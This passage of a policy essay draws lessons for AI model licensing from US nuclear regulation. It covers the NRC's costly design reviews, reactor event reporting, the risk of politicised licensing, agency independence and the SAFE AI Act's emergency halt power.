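Critics of licensing cite the NRC as a warning. According to Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Deregulation* (2025), licensing a reactor can take nine years. NuScale, which develops small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor to get one design certified, and still needed a license. A process like that would be useless for AI models, which developers replace within months, and would favor the companies that could afford it.

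This is a serious objection to approval before release, but a much weaker one to event reporting. The industry's own estimate from the early 1980s works out to about 66,000 hours a year for scram reports from every plant. Even at that rate, NuScale's two million hours would have covered about 30 years of reports. An AI license could therefore copy the reactor reporting rules without the long design review. For example, it could let a developer release a model once the developer had filed its list of safeguards and the model had passed a short set of tests.

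Hanson (2025) argues in *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation* that the Trump administration may do more harm than good by trying to build new reactors outside the NRC's public licensing process.

A government could also use licenses to reward friends and punish critics. The NRC began as an independent agency partly to limit such political pressure, but the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes how executive orders in 2025 reduced that independence. Sunstein would like an AI commission to be independent too, but thinks Congress probably no longer has the constitutional power to create an independent one. Without that independence, published reasons for licensing decisions and court review would matter even more than they do for reactors.

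Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the government could halt a model but would lack most of the standards and inspections it would need to decide whether to do so.
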